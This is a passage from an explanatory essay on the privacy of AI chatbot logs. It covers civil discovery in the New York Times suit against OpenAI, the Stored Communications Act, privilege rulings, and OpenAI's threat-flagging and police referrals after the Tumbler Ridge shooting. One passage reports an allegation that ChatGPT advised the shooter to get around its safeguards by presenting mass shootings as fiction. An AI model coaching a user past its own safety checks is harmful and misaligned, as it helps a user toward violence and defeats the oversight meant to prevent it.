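Companies backed down when a change was sudden, easy to explain and easy to reverse, as with WhatsApp's deadline and OpenAI's checkbox. But Facebook had shared data with outside apps, and WhatsApp with Facebook, for years before most users heard about it, and by then the sharing was part of the business.

This measure may understate the effect of reputation, because a company that fears a backlash may abandon a plan before anyone outside hears of it. But the same fear gives a company a reason to hide a change or spread it over several years. An AI provider that wanted to make more use of chat logs could start with new accounts, make the setting hard to find for existing ones, and widen the permitted purposes a little with each revision of its terms. WhatsApp had far more trouble over a notice that everyone saw in 2021 than over the data sharing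 it began in 2016. Unless the law requires a prominent notice for every important change, a company can get into more trouble for disclosing a change than for making it.

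## Chat logs as evidence in civil lawsuits

Even after a user quits in protest, anyone who sues her or the provider can ask a court for her old conversations for as long as the provider keeps them. Providers often resist these requests. Users' privacy then depends on the rules about who may demand which records, and on how much the provider chose to keep.

### What each side can demand

In an American civil lawsuit, both sides gather evidence before trial, in a process called discovery. Each can require the other to hand over documents, and can send outsiders a subpoena, a binding demand for records. Under the federal rules, the records must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportionate. If someone objects, the judge weighs what is at stake and how much the records would help against the burden of producing them. Relevance is easy to show, so disputes about user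 data are mostly about proportionality.

A judge who allows a demand for sensitive records will often add a protective order, which limits who may see them and for what purpose. The order might let only the opposing lawyers and their experts read them. But the opponent may be the person someone wanted to keep the records from, and anything the lawyers file as evidence can become public unless the judge seals it.

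If Nora's husband filed for divorce and sought custody of their children, state rules would apply, but they mostly resemble the federal ones. His lawyer could ask her for every chatbot conversation about the debt, the marriage or the children. Her four paragraphs about the hidden $9,000 are almost certainly relevant. What she wrote about the lump is less obviously relevant, though a lawyer could argue that her health bears on custody. If she deleted the conversation when she already expected a lawsuit, the court could penalise her for destroying evidence.

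### Search queries, viewing logs and a widow in Georgia

Courts faced demands for bulk user data long before chatbots. In *Gonzales v. Google* (2006), the US government was defending a law meant to keep minors away from sexual material online. It asked search companies for data to help show that filtering software worked poorly. AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo supplied some, but Google refused. The government had first demanded two months of queries, but by the hearing it wanted only 5,000 queries and 50,000 web addresses from Google's index, with no user names.

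Judge James Ware ordered Google to provide the addresses but not the queries. He thought the queries would add little to the addresses, and Google could lose its users' trust by handing them over. He also worried about privacy, since people type their names and other identifying details into a search box. He didn't decide whether federal communications law barred the demand.

In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), Judge Louis Stanton ordered Google, YouTube's owner, to hand over YouTube's viewing logs. Viacom, a media company, had sued both companies for copyright infringement and wanted the logs to find out whether pirated clips drew more viewers than other videos. The logs filled 12 terabytes and listed the video, the time, the user's login name and the computer's internet address for each viewing. Stanton called the privacy concerns speculative. After a public outcry, the parties agreed within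 two weeks that Google would replace the login names and internet addresses with codes.

Viacom had no substitute for YouTube's logs and was suing the company that owned them, whereas the government in *Gonzales* had a near substitute for the queries and wanted them for a lawsuit to which Google wasn't a party. An AI provider accused of wrongdoing is in the same position as YouTube.

Replacing names with codes does not reliably hide people's identities. In August 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers, with a number in place of each name. Within days two New York Times reporters had traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people called Arnold and houses sold in her subdivision. The number linked her searches, and very few people fitted all of them, although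 no single query identified her.

A single conversation with a chatbot can identify the user even after the company has removed her name. If Nora told a chatbot that she is 44, keeps a school's accounts, has found a lump and owes $9,000 that her husband doesn't know about, he would recognise her if he read the conversation.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced some of those articles. Other publishers and a group of authors brought similar suits. Judge Sidney Stein is now hearing the cases together in federal court in New York, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages discovery.

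The publishers wanted chat logs to see how often ChatGPT copied their work. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all logs "that would otherwise be deleted". Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered supposedly temporary chats, as well as outputs to paying developers that OpenAI normally kept for 30 days. If a user had deleted a conversation about her health, expecting it to be erased soon, OpenAI now had to keep it because of a dispute about newspaper articles.

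OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, although it still had to keep the data it had already set aside. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* presents this as a victory that restored users' control over their chats. In a motion for sanctions, however, the publishers allege that OpenAI went on deleting logs while the order was in force and took no steps to comply (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

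### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted in the summer of 2025. OpenAI began to retrieve the conversations and remove names, contact details and other identifiers. In October the two sides found that they disagreed about whether OpenAI would hand over the whole sample. The publishers had expected to receive it, and say that OpenAI went back on its word. OpenAI says that it had agreed only to create a sample for searching.

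OpenAI's alternative had three steps:

1. Software would search the 20 million conversations for agreed terms and for n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words, that also appeared in the plaintiffs' works.
2. OpenAI would hand over the matching conversations under confidentiality rules.
3. For all the others, it would supply labels showing what kind of help the user had wanted, but not the text.

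The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations had a specific connection to their works. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations, and OpenAI would have kept the rest.

The proposal would have spared nearly everyone in the sample, but it would have left the accused company in charge of the search. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, notes that when one party controls the tools and the matching rules, its opponent may be unable to check whether the results are complete. For example, a search for long runs of matching words might miss a close paraphrase of an article.

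In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and in December she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that conversations that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. OpenAI relies partly on the many uses of ChatGPT that have nothing to do with news, so it would have struggled to argue that evidence of those uses was irrelevant. Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were "sincere" but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. She had also asked why OpenAI should be treated differently from Anthropic, which was producing 5 million conversations in a suit by music publishers. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered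 them.

In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that each safeguard was inadequate. Its software removed names and numbers but wasn't designed to remove medical details, finances or trading strategies, which can be private even when nobody knows whose they are. The protective order couldn't undo the initial disclosure to the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts. OpenAI cited AOL's mistake as a warning and mentioned that the Times's own reporters had exposed it. It also complained that Wang had let the Times withhold its staff's chat logs while ordering the production of strangers' conversations.

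Reducing the sample protected most conversations but a smaller share of users. Suppose OpenAI had 20 billion conversations and picked 20 million at random, so that each had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. A user with 500 of those conversations would have about a 39% chance of having at least one in the sample (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

The risk that someone would identify her is much lower than in the AOL case, because AOL put its data on the open internet. Ryan Kriger, a former lawyer in the FTC's privacy division, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that he couldn't imagine the publishers' lawyers trying. He is probably right, but strangers may still read about her illness and her marriage without knowing her name, and people differ in how much that would bother them.

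Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision in which an appeals court stopped a judge from giving a regulator thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to the relevant ones. Stein answered that those recordings were secret and possibly illegal, whereas users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which had kept them lawfully. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. He could overturn Wang only for a clear error or a mistake of law, and he found neither, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

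Stein's point about voluntary disclosure resembles the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court declined six months later to apply to Okello Chatrie's location history. That decision concerned the police, not private litigants, so it doesn't overrule Stein, but it makes it harder to argue that people stop caring about the privacy of a record once a company stores it.

### Whose fault is the stockpile?

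A court can't order a company to hand over a conversation it never kept. Kriger said of OpenAI, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." Matthew Sag, who teaches AI law at Emory University, thought OpenAI's resistance made more sense as public relations than as a legal position.

The criticism is fair, but it leaves out that Nora wants her old conversations to be there when she logs in, and that a chatbot can't draw on conversations its provider has erased. OpenAI has since said that it plans to encrypt chats with keys held on users' devices, which might let it offer a history it can't read. But OpenAI also kept some chats for its own purposes. According to the publishers, by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million conversations, already stripped of identifying details, for an internal project called Giraffe that tested for copied text.

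OpenAI's privacy argument also keeps evidence from people who are suing it. When a group of authors sued OpenAI in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the company demanded their chat logs. A self-interested argument can still be correct, and users had nobody else in court to make it, but the company's interests may not always match theirs.

### Redactions, more logs and a motion for sanctions

OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly 1,000 per conversation. It had removed too much for anyone to study the logs, and Wang called the result "unusable". AOL had made the opposite mistake by removing too little to protect its users. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

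On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more ChatGPT conversations. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026), so they might show more copying than later ones. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described the logs as anonymous and recently discovered, and reported that the parties would discuss privacy safeguards at a confidential settlement conference.

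The publishers say these were the Giraffe set and a smaller one of 10 million. In their July 2026 motion, they allege that OpenAI had already built tools to search its logs but told the court for two years that it couldn't readily do so. They want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the company deleted billions of others.

OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In a later response, it said that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). There seems to be no public ruling on the sanctions motion yet.

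That ruling matters to users because the billions of lost logs include conversations they deleted or held in ChatGPT's temporary mode. If a court punishes OpenAI for losing them, a provider that expects lawsuits will have a reason to keep everything, even conversations its users ask it to delete. Courts require companies to stop deleting relevant records once they can foresee a suit, and a large AI provider can nearly always foresee one.

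Both sides asked Stein on 4 September 2026 to decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million logs, which record conversations of people outside the lawsuit, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. That is about one in 830,000, though the publishers argue that OpenAI's deletions and substitutions skewed the sample. The ruling was still pending in November, when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) described the briefs supporting OpenAI. Stein then gave the publishers until 25 November to seek judgment on ChatGPT's outputs, and OpenAI until 11 December to respond, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

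### How the Stored Communications Act blocks subpoenas

In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI told Wang that no court would let someone who sued Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. OpenAI was probably right about Gmail, but one reason is the SCA, which its appeal to Stein never mentioned. Congress passed the SCA to fill gaps in the Fourth Amendment's protection of electronic messages. A company that receives a civil subpoena has to answer three questions.

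1. Does the Act cover the service? It covers an electronic communication service, which lets users send or receive messages, and a remote computing service, which offers the public storage or processing. One company can be both. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a court placed unopened messages on Facebook and MySpace in the first category and opened ones in the second.
2. Does the subpoena ask for content? The text of an email is content. The account holder's name and the times she logged in are not, and the Act lets a provider give such records to private parties.
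3. Does an exception apply? A provider may disclose content with the consent of the sender or the recipient, in response to a warrant, in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or where it needs to do so to run the service or protect its own property. Congress listed no exception for civil subpoenas, and courts have concluded that providers must refuse them.

Stanton applied the Act in *Viacom*. He gave Viacom the viewing logs but refused it the contents of videos that users had marked as private.

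The SCA protects users more firmly than the rules of discovery, which allowed Wang to decide that the publishers' need outweighed users' privacy. If the SCA covers a service and no exception applies, a judge can't order disclosure of content, however useful it would be.

### Whether a chatbot qualifies

Congress wrote the SCA for messages that a company carries or stores between people, but a chatbot user is talking to the company's own software. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, concludes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and replies are both protected anyway. She points out that courts have for 20 years treated what passes between a browser and a website as electronic communication, with no human at the other end, and that they have also treated search queries as content.

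Pfefferkorn also draws on a paper by Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, specialists in surveillance law. They argue from the Act's legislative history that a prompt can be the content of a communication even if no other person receives it, and that AI companies are at least remote computing services. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) says chatbots may well belong to both categories, since they transmit prompts and store a history. It adds that no reported decision has directly addressed the question.

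Federal agents seem to share this view. Homeland Security investigators cited the SCA when they sought a warrant for an OpenAI user's data in 2025. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession by the government but admits the investigators may have copied the wording from an application for someone's emails.

The website cases show that a prompt is an electronic communication, but that helps her only if the chatbot company provides one of the two kinds of service the Act covers. In 2005 a federal court held that the airline JetBlue provided neither, although customers sent it messages through its website. The same might be true of a chatbot company. The company might also count as the recipient of the prompt, and the exception for a recipient's consent would then let it disclose the text.

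The case for treating a chatbot provider as a remote computing service is stronger, because a chatbot processes data for the public. But the Act protects content held by such a service only if the provider isn't authorised to access it for anything other than storage or processing. A provider whose terms allow it to train on chats or use them to choose advertisements may fail that test, which would weaken its argument for withholding the chats from litigants.

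Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence over the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. The shooter had talked to ChatGPT, and OpenAI wanted to keep the logs filed in the case secret. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California refused to seal them in full, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

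The public has a general right to see court records, so a company that wants them sealed must give specific and compelling reasons. OpenAI cited the SCA, among other laws, but Corley found that OpenAI, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not hold that the Act never applies. The dispute was about whether the public could read documents already before the court, and she had no subpoena to enforce. Her order doesn't bind other courts, and another company, or OpenAI with a better argument, could still persuade another judge that the Act applies.

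Still, lawyers who want chat logs can cite the order. The case is also an example of a provider invoking privacy when the evidence might embarrass it. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy, that the province opposed it, and that much of the material had already appeared in the press. She said a central issue in the case was how ChatGPT replied to a user who had said she was a minor with mental health problems.

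### Asking the user instead

Nora's husband can demand the conversations from her without winning the argument about the SCA, because the Act restrains providers. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), the city had to authorise its pager company to release text messages, because the city's legal right to obtain them gave it control over them. A court in Kansas later ordered a litigant to consent to the release of his stored emails. An article in *Colorado Lawyer* argues that anyone who can log in and export a chat history controls it in the same sense, and advises lawyers to request it from the opposing party, not the provider.

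In its April 2026 policy on civil requests, OpenAI (2026) warned that it might object if a litigant hadn't first tried to get the data from the other party. OpenAI accepts only subpoenas and orders that a California court has issued or endorsed. The request should identify the account, for instance by an email address, and specify the records and the period. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses anything, where the law allows. That gives Nora a chance to object, which the people in the sample of 20 million never had. But OpenAI doesn't promise to refuse every civil subpoena for content. It will provide whatever "applicable laws" permit, which depends on the unsettled question of what the SCA covers.

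The Washington Post counted 12 cases in which chat logs had served as evidence. That is a small number for products with more than a billion users, though the newspaper could count only the cases it found, and evidence exchanged before a settlement rarely becomes public. Many of the logs came from users' own devices. If police or an opponent in a lawsuit can take a conversation from a phone or laptop, neither the provider's lawyers nor encryption on its servers will protect it. The owner can protect it only by deleting it before a duty to keep it arises.

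### Chatbots as lawyers and confidants

Privilege keeps some relevant conversations out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Nora asked the chatbot how her husband might use the debt in a custody fight, so she might hope one of these rules covers the answer.

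*United States v. Heppner* (2026) suggests that courts would not protect a litigant's conversations with a chatbot about her case. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work through his possible defences, and federal agents found the exchanges on devices they seized. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them, even though Heppner had later shared them with his lawyers. They weren't privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and because Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality when Anthropic's terms allowed it to collect his conversations and disclose them to the authorities. They weren't work product because his lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. Rakoff left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer had directed the research.

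The reasoning about confidentiality may be too broad. Email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages to the authorities, but courts don't normally treat a client's email to her lawyer as public because of this. The absence of a lawyer is a stronger reason for the decision.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, refused the company's request for records of how the plaintiff had used AI tools in the case. The plaintiff, Sohyon Warner, was representing herself in a suit over alleged discrimination at work. Patti treated ChatGPT as a tool and not a person, so Warner hadn't given up work product protection by typing into it. A litigant loses that protection only by revealing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, whereas telling almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege.

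The different facts help reconcile the decisions. Warner was preparing her own civil case, and the federal rules protect what a party or her lawyer prepares. Heppner, in a criminal case, had lawyers but acted without them. Lawyers' own prompts are probably even better protected. In *Tremblay*, a district judge held that prompts written by the authors' lawyers revealed how those lawyers thought about the case, so OpenAI could obtain only the prompts the authors had relied on in their complaint. Nora, who asked about custody before any lawsuit and without a lawyer, resembles Heppner more than Warner.

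Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 for a new "AI privilege", saying that people talk to ChatGPT as they would to a doctor or a lawyer. The best precedent for extending privilege is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court protected conversations with psychotherapists. The Court reasoned that patients who feared disclosure wouldn't speak freely. Society would then lose the benefits of therapy, and courts would gain little evidence, because patients wouldn't have made the damaging admissions.

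That argument is weaker for chatbots because people already confide in them without any privilege. The survey by Tran and colleagues suggests that they often do so without much confidence that their chats will stay private. A privilege might encourage people who now hold back to confide, but it would also keep a great deal of existing evidence out of court.

The boundaries of a privilege would also be hard to draw. A privilege for every conversation would cover conversations about fraud as well as those about recipes. If the privilege were limited to medical, psychological and legal advice, a judge would have to divide up Nora's four paragraphs, which discuss her health, her marriage and her legal position together. Privileges also normally survive the holder's death, so a provider might cite a dead user's privilege to withhold evidence of what its chatbot had told him.

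Doctors, lawyers and therapists also owe duties in return for confidentiality. They need licences, which they can lose, and their patients or clients can sue them for betraying a confidence. In many American states, a therapist whose patient seriously threatens to kill someone must take steps to protect the intended victim, even if that means calling the police. Anyone who proposes to treat a chatbot as a therapist has to decide whether its provider should have that duty too.

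## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and what OpenAI tells the police

In June 2025 OpenAI had to decide, as a therapist does with a threatening patient, whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user in Canada who had been describing gun violence. It banned the account but didn't report the user, who killed eight people eight months later. Privacy regulators and angry users had mostly pressed data holders to look at less private data and share less of it, but since the shooting, ministers and bereaved families have pressed OpenAI to report more to the police.

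### The account OpenAI banned

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's monitoring software flagged her account. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises the Journal's account of a meeting at which staff wanted to report violent users more often and the legal team argued for users' privacy. Employees with a conscience don't always protect privacy, and in this case they wanted to disclose a user's chats.

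Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who returned, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public, as its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. The Standard reported that 27 people were injured. In a letter to the town that spring, Sam Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI hadn't alerted the police. He acknowledged "the harm and irreversible loss your community has suffered" (Fortune, 2026).

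The first seven families to sue OpenAI accused it of staying silent to protect its reputation and its planned stock market listing, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026). Witnesses announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, The Canadian Press reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued the company for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

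The lawsuits also concern ChatGPT's replies. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. The public may soon be able to check this, since a judge has ordered the release of most of the logs filed in the case.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can reach the police:

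1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as threatening or harmless), lists of blocked terms and models that reason about the text.
2. A trained reviewer reads a flagged conversation, along with what surrounds it and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
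3. A small number of serious cases get a longer investigation against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If OpenAI sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police.

In 2025 OpenAI said it was not telling the police about users who talked about harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. ChatGPT directs these users to crisis services instead, and OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked.

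The software and the reviewers both noticed Van Rootselaar's first account, but OpenAI didn't tell the police because her messages didn't meet its threshold for doing so. It said at the time of the shooting that they hadn't shown a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". O'Leary described the test as "credible and imminent planning", which is much stricter, because a credible plan for next year would meet the first test but not the second.

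The present criteria let OpenAI report users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under these criteria. She also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI had already relaxed its test by February, it could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year.

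OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI gave no earlier figure, but the Journal had reported that it usually made 15 to 30 a year. If that is right, OpenAI now makes as many referrals in a week or two as it used to make in a year.

### Why most flags are wrong

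Most flags from software that looks for violent plans are wrong because real cases are so rare, as with alarms that detect snooping employees. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot in a month, and 100 of them are planning a killing and mention it. The software flags 90 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 50,000 people. These include novelists, gamers and people furious with an ex, and only about one flag in 560 is correct.

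Reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they report 60 of the 90 dangerous users and one in 200 of the harmless ones, which is 250 people. The police receive 310 reports, about a fifth of which concern dangerous users. If the company lowers its threshold for reporting, and reviewers now report 80 of the 90 dangerous users and one in 50 of the harmless ones, the police receive reports on 20 more dangerous people and 750 more harmless ones. That is about 38 more harmless people for each additional dangerous one.

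These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's could be much better or worse. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many of its referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations they were drawn from. But any company that relaxes its threshold faces the same kind of trade-off. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the police do with a report, because a chance to prevent a murder seems to justify 38 unnecessary phone calls but not 38 unnecessary armed raids.

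Most of the harmless people are never reported to the police, but a stranger still reads their conversations. If Nora typed on a bad night that she could kill her husband, a reviewer would probably see within a minute that she didn't mean it, but he might have to read about the lump and the debt to be certain.

### Two men OpenAI reported

In March 2026, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. He soon wrote about raping and murdering his former girlfriend, and said he would kill her before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his chats to the county sheriff. Officers visited the woman and learned that he had been harassing her by phone, text and social media. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking and two other charges. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese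 summary of a USA Today report, says he received eight years' probation, with no prison time and no felony conviction on his record.

In Brazil, the police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had again told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian government. The farmer denies guilt. After he had spent 54 days in custody, a judge released him because the investigation had fallen behind schedule, according to Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*. He must wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son.

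The Florida case is good evidence for referrals, because the police found a frightened woman and a record of harassment independent of the chats. The Brazilian case is harder to judge while the man's guilt is undecided.

In both cases investigators apparently received only what the user had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The farmer's lawyer has objected to this, with some reason. Without the replies, a story that the chatbot helped develop can look like a plan the user made alone. Omitting them also hides any encouragement the chatbot gave. Whether it gave any is a central question in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, and OpenAI has a stake in the answer.

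### Should a provider act on what it sees?

Solomon believes any company with an opportunity to alert the police should take it. "We were really disturbed," he said of the reports about OpenAI, in Daily Sabah's *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action*. His argument is strongest once an employee has read a believable threat, because the user has already lost her privacy to a stranger. Not reporting the threat then mainly protects her from the consequences and leaves the possible victims in danger. Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting the following February, but it would have given the police a chance to investigate.

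Critics worry about chatbot providers routinely informing on their users. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Futurism collected more practical objections when OpenAI's practice became widely known. Critics said that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse, and that a malicious user could impersonate someone else and type threats so that the police raid the victim's home.

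Referrals could also discourage people from seeking help. EFF gives the example of someone who wants to ask how to escape an abusive relationship, but might not if she thought the police could read her messages. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts has even more reason to keep quiet, and if he does, the chatbot can't calm him down and the provider can't warn anyone. No one seems to have a good measure of how often this happens. Tran and colleagues' respondents confided in ChatGPT despite their doubts about privacy, so the effect may be modest for ordinary secrets, but it could be much larger for confessions of violent thoughts.

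A therapist with a duty to warn knows the patient, can ask more questions and can see him again. OpenAI's reviewers have a transcript of someone they have never met. That is a good reason for OpenAI to use a stricter threshold than a therapist's for reporting a threat, but not a good reason to never report one.

OpenAI currently sets its own threshold for referring users to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, points out that proposals to restrict young people's access to chatbots wouldn't settle what a provider must do when it detects alarming behaviour. Canada's AI safety institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols in April, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including referral counts by country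 or any measure of how often it is wrong.

Other providers have disclosed less. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting users to the police, though it reported two Claude users within six weeks, one of whom had allegedly threatened its chief executive.

If companies decide for themselves whom to report, they will probably report too many people. A murder victim's family can sue a provider that did not alert the police, and the press will cover the case for months. A harmless user who is reported may never find out why the police called, and would struggle to prove any loss. In the inequality adapted from Becker, L was the loss from being caught abusing data, but since Tumbler Ridge a provider also risks a large loss by leaving data alone.

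### What governments can demand

OpenAI makes its referrals to the police voluntarily, but governments can also compel it to disclose data. OpenAI (2026) sets out what the company requires from American authorities. It accepts a subpoena for account data, such as a name, an email address or payment details, and investigators can often issue one without a judge's approval. It requires a search warrant or an equivalent order for the text of chats, so a judge must first find probable cause. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, it may disclose data without either, but the official has to explain why there is no time to get an order and how the data would help. As with civil requests, OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing data, unless the law forbids this or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive.

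Investigators can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek an order, and can extend the period once. If Nora deleted her chats the day after such a request, the police could still obtain them.

OpenAI received eight requests for chat content in the first half of 2024. The table shows how the numbers have grown since.

| Period | Chat content | Account data | Emergencies |
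|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 (10 answered, 77%) | 57 (43 answered, 75%) | 1 (answered) |
| July–December 2025 | 75 (62 answered, 83%) | 224 (146 answered, 65%) | 10 (1 answered) |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from OpenAI's half-yearly reports, and those for 2026 from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which gives only the number of requests received. Demands for content have grown 18-fold in two years. ChatGPT gained many users over the same period, which explains part of the increase but probably not all of it. The figures exclude secret national security demands, which the law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 of these for the second half of 2025.

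Anthropic received far fewer requests in the second half of 2025. It answered both demands for content and seven of the 20 for account data, and it had no emergency requests. Both companies' totals are tiny compared with those of older data holders. Meta received more than 300,000 government requests for user data worldwide in the first half of 2024, several hundred times as many as OpenAI did in the first half of 2026.

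OpenAI seems to approach the police about chats more often than the police approach OpenAI. It made over 200 referrals in three months, and received 146 demands for content in the six months before. The warrant requirement is the strongest legal protection chat logs have against the police, but it doesn't apply when a company discloses them voluntarily. The Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, has an exception that allows disclosure in emergencies.

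Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* argued that the Fourth Amendment should protect chats even from compelled disclosure without a warrant. They preferred the Constitution to the Stored Communications Act because the Act doesn't require courts to exclude evidence that the police obtain by violating it. The Supreme Court's later ruling for Okello Chatrie strengthens their case.

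### Reports of child abuse

OpenAI files far more reports about child abuse than about violence. Between January and June 2026 it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that passes them on to the police. A report can include the abusive material and information about the user and the victim. OpenAI explains that one user can generate several reports, so the number of people involved is smaller.

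A federal statute requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and they can be fined for knowingly failing to do so. The statute doesn't require them to search for it, but most large platforms search voluntarily.

Congress had a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary. If the government ordered companies to search everyone's files, courts could treat the companies as its agents, and their searches might then need warrants. A law requiring American providers to scan every chat for violent plans would raise the same problem, but one requiring them only to report credible threats they had already found probably wouldn't. Such a reporting law could also replace each company's private threshold for reporting with a public one.

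### Searching everyone's prompts

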